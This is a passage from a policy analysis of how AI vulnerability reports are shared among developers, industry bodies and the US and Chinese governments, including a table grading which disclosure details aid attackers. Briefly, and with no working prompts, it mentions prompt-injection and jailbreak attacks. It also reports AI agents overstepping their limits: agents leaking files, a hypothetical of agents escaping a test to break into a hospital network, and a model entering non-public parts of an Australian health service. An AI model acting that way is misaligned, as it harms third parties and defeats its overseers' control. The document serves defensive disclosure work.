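A developer that receives a flaw report usually has no duty to warn its competitors. If the researcher in Case 1 reports the shared jailbreak to only one of the three developers, the other two may not hear of it for months.

Under the reporting laws, information goes to governments, customers and component makers, but not to a rival whose model has the same weakness. The Irish response team would forward a report on Case 2, the agent that leaks files, to its counterparts in other EU countries, and MIIT would pass one to CNCERT. Neither law clearly requires those bodies to tell another company that its agent might obey the same hidden text, so developers rely mostly on voluntary arrangements.

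### The voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to what Case 1 needs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in advanced models, threats to them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. In principle, an OpenAI engineer who learns of a universal jailbreak can describe it to the other five companies without negotiating a new contract.

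The Forum publishes little about what its members exchange. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models. This is weak evidence that they also share jailbreaks, because copying threatens the members' own business, while jailbreaks usually harm outsiders. Separately, in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results.

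MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit a report of an attack on an AI system. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with trusted contributors, so a bank can learn that someone tricked another bank's chatbot without learning which bank. Most members use or defend AI systems rather than develop the largest models, so the scheme suits Case 2 better than Case 1. The anonymised reports stay inside the group, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings have prevented an attack.

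The US government also plans an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks and other industries have long had such centres, where competitors share warnings about attacks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also told federal agencies to share AI vulnerabilities they know about with companies "as appropriate", which lets the agencies keep some secret. There is no public record yet of the centre sharing any information.

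Governments also test AI through a shared network. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and later renamed it to emphasise measurement and evaluation. China is not a member. Members have run joint tests, including one in 2025 on whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. They published mainly what they had learned about testing, which helps other testers but does not show developers which flaws to fix. An institute that examines an unreleased model usually needs the developer's cooperation, and may have to keep the details from other members.

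### What competition law, secrecy and trust prevent

Competitors that share information can break competition law if they end up coordinating what they sell. Suppose six developers discover that hidden text can hijack any agent that reads email. They can probably describe the attack to one another and compare defences. But if they also agreed not to sell an email agent until next year, even for good reasons, they would be agreeing not to compete.

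The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause them concern. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted much of this sharing from federal antitrust law. But the Act deals with threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, so it may not cover a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text. The Act is also temporary. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, so companies should check whether it is in force before relying on it. The antitrust risk in describing a jailbreak to a competitor looks small even without the exemption, though a cautious lawyer may still advise waiting.

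Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to sharing. A useful report may reveal how a developer's filters work, and a written record that the developer knew about a flaw could help someone who later sues it. A bounty's non-disclosure agreement can also stop the finder from telling other developers, though the finder may be the only person with a reason to tell them all.

A Chinese developer that joined a group like the Forum could tell Google about an undisclosed flaw in Gemini, but China's vulnerability regulations (RMSV) would bar it from sending the same message to the whole group. The other members would know that anything they told the Chinese company about its own product might reach MIIT within two days.

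### Whether China's rule discourages foreign finders

Some foreigners may not tell Chinese companies about flaws because they worry that an intelligence agency might see the reports the two-day rule requires. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) describes a small team in California that said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading attack program, that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. If the team explained the flaw to Tencent, which makes WeChat, Tencent would have two days to report it to MIIT.

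This worry is most reasonable when products share a flaw. A report about the Chinese chatbot in Case 1 would also show MIIT how to jailbreak the two American ones. An American developer that found the jailbreak in its own model would have good reason to fix it before telling a Chinese competitor.

There is little evidence of AI flaw information being withheld from Chinese companies. Microsoft's limits on early warnings to Chinese security companies are the nearest parallel, but they concern ordinary software. In the best-documented AI case, CERT/CC told the Chinese developer DeepSeek about the "Inception" jailbreak on the same day as four Western developers. If DeepSeek had treated the jailbreak as a vulnerability, China's MIIT could have had the details 48 days before the public. There is no public record of whether DeepSeek told MIIT.

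Much AI safety research is also never reported privately. Chinese and American academics publish jailbreaks, often with code. In September 2025 CAISI published tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek could use the findings to improve its safeguards. It could also see them as advertising for its competitors, since the US commerce secretary cited them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

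Foreigners also have a practical reason to share flaw information, because many of them use Chinese open-weight models. Amazon's coding service Kiro Web, for instance, offers DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. If an American company found a backdoor in such a model and didn't disclose it, other Americans would remain exposed. This reason is weaker for jailbreaks, since anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway.

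The two-day rule seems more likely to delay foreign reports than to stop them. An American developer whose model shares a flaw with a Chinese model can fix its own model first and then tell the Chinese developer. This leaves Chinese users exposed for longer, because their developer starts work on the flaw later.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

A flaw report that arrives after an open-weight model's release may be too late to help most people who have copies. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen the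 model's safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

Z.ai held back the product itself, whereas an ordinary embargo holds back news of a flaw. While Z.ai controlled every copy, it could have removed a backdoor reported on day 5 for everyone. If the same report had come on day 15, after release, Z.ai could only have issued a corrected version that people were free to ignore. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

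The delay could not help as much with jailbreaks. Z.ai could train the model to refuse more requests, but someone could later retrain a downloaded copy to accept them.

It also gave other companies some time to repair their software before attackers had the model, though two weeks is short. If a repair takes nine days, the average that Cary and Del Rosso cite, a flaw reported on day 5 is fixed by the release date, but one reported on day 10 stays open until day 19. Z.ai has published only a small share of the flaws in its disclosure ledger, which suggests a long backlog of repairs, although makers may already have fixed some of the unpublished flaws. Small open-source projects were unlikely to be among the selected partners, but Z.ai offered to have a GLM model scan their code.

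A fixed date is easy to plan around, but it doesn't depend on what the testers find. If they had found a serious flaw on day 13, Z.ai would have had to miss its date or release a model it knew was flawed. A better announcement would state a minimum delay and the test results required for release.

### The alert channel between the United States and China

The United States wants to set up a way for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents, though not about flaws that have caused no harm. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". The talks did not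 cover controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

China agreed to the AI safety channel within a week. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced the channel and a dialogue on AI that would meet again in November (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). The two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

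Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. In an interview, he suggested that an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped persuade Beijing of the danger (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

In November Bessent added that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would come closer to sharing information about flaws, because a test that exposes a weakness in one country's models may expose the same weakness in the other's.

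The channel's rules remain unclear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that when the White House announced the channel, nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that by 17 November neither government had said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

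Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a hospital network in Shanghai. The US government could promptly tell China that this was an accident, which internet addresses the agents were using and when they were shut down, without needing to explain how they escaped. But it could do this only if it knew about the accident, and no general federal law requires the company to report one. The company may not know either. OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it ended.

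A common model for a channel between the United States and China on AI risks is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987 and which operate around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, thinks the model could help if the two countries avoid its limitations. Unlike missiles, which governments control, most of the AI systems likely to cause an incident are run by private companies.

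*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Regular exchanges would also let each side learn how the other describes incidents.

A bilateral channel leaves out every other country. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. Australia would need its own arrangement to receive a warning about such an incident.

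Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a more substantial agreement, but this needs confirmation from a stronger source. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). By early December there was no public report of an alert sent through the channel.

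### Suspicion on both sides

Earlier in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI had warned that Chinese companies were using distillation to copy leading American models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. If an American developer explained how it detects distillation, it would help the companies it accuses avoid detection.

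That month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also warned that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that threatened China's critical infrastructure. He did not say that anyone had used either model against China, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product.

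Both warnings have some basis, but agencies that collect software flaws helped issue them. Chen's ministry runs one of China's vulnerability databases, and the NSA kept the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue secret, so each side can suspect that the other wants flaw reports for attack as well as defence.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that China also fears "security" could become a tool for restricting its technological development (Gulf News). The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

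Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists those controls among the issues the dialogue must address, along with open-source models and China's access to American ones. It also describes a 2024 meeting in Geneva to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. With technical experts on only one side, such a group would struggle to compare tests for prompt injection.

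Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rivalry could overshadow the new dialogue, but thinks the Hugging Face break-in makes regular communication more necessary. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

### Which facts are safe to share

The table grades what a flaw report might contain by how much it would help an attacker.

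| Information | Use to defenders | Use to attackers | Who could have it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a type of flaw exists | Shows what to test for | Usually low | The public and other governments |
| How a developer fixed it | Saves others from repeating the work | Low to moderate, since it may reveal what is still exposed | Other developers |
| Fingerprints of backdoored files | Lets people check their copies | Low | Everyone who may have a copy |
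| Affected products and success rates | Shows how urgent the problem is | Moderate, since it helps them choose targets | Affected developers and a coordinator |
| A working prompt or trigger phrase | Lets engineers reproduce the flaw | High | Only people who can fix or investigate it |
| Code that automates the attack | Allows repeated tests | Very high | The affected developer, under agreed controls |

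The first row has exceptions, since even a one-sentence description of a prompt injection can reveal most of the attack. For an attack that hides text in calendar invitations, an early warning could say only that agents with calendar access may follow instructions from strangers, and advise companies to require approval before an agent sends anything.

Developers can't rely on the low-risk facts alone, because the most dangerous details are often the most useful for repairs. A company that hears about a new type of jailbreak can start testing, but it may need working prompts to confirm that its own model is vulnerable. If, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, those examples should go to every developer that can use them and to as few other people as possible.

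American export rules similarly distinguish written descriptions from attack tools. The RMSV's ban on telling foreigners about undisclosed flaws doesn't clearly distinguish a general warning from working code. A Chinese researcher may therefore have to wait until a flaw is public before sending even a cautious warning abroad.

In Case 1, all three developers need the exact wording of the jailbreak, while other developers could begin testing with a general description. In Case 3, which involves a backdoored open-weight model, a message between the US and Chinese governments could include the model's name, the fingerprints of the affected files and advice to stop using them, and neither government would need the trigger phrase.
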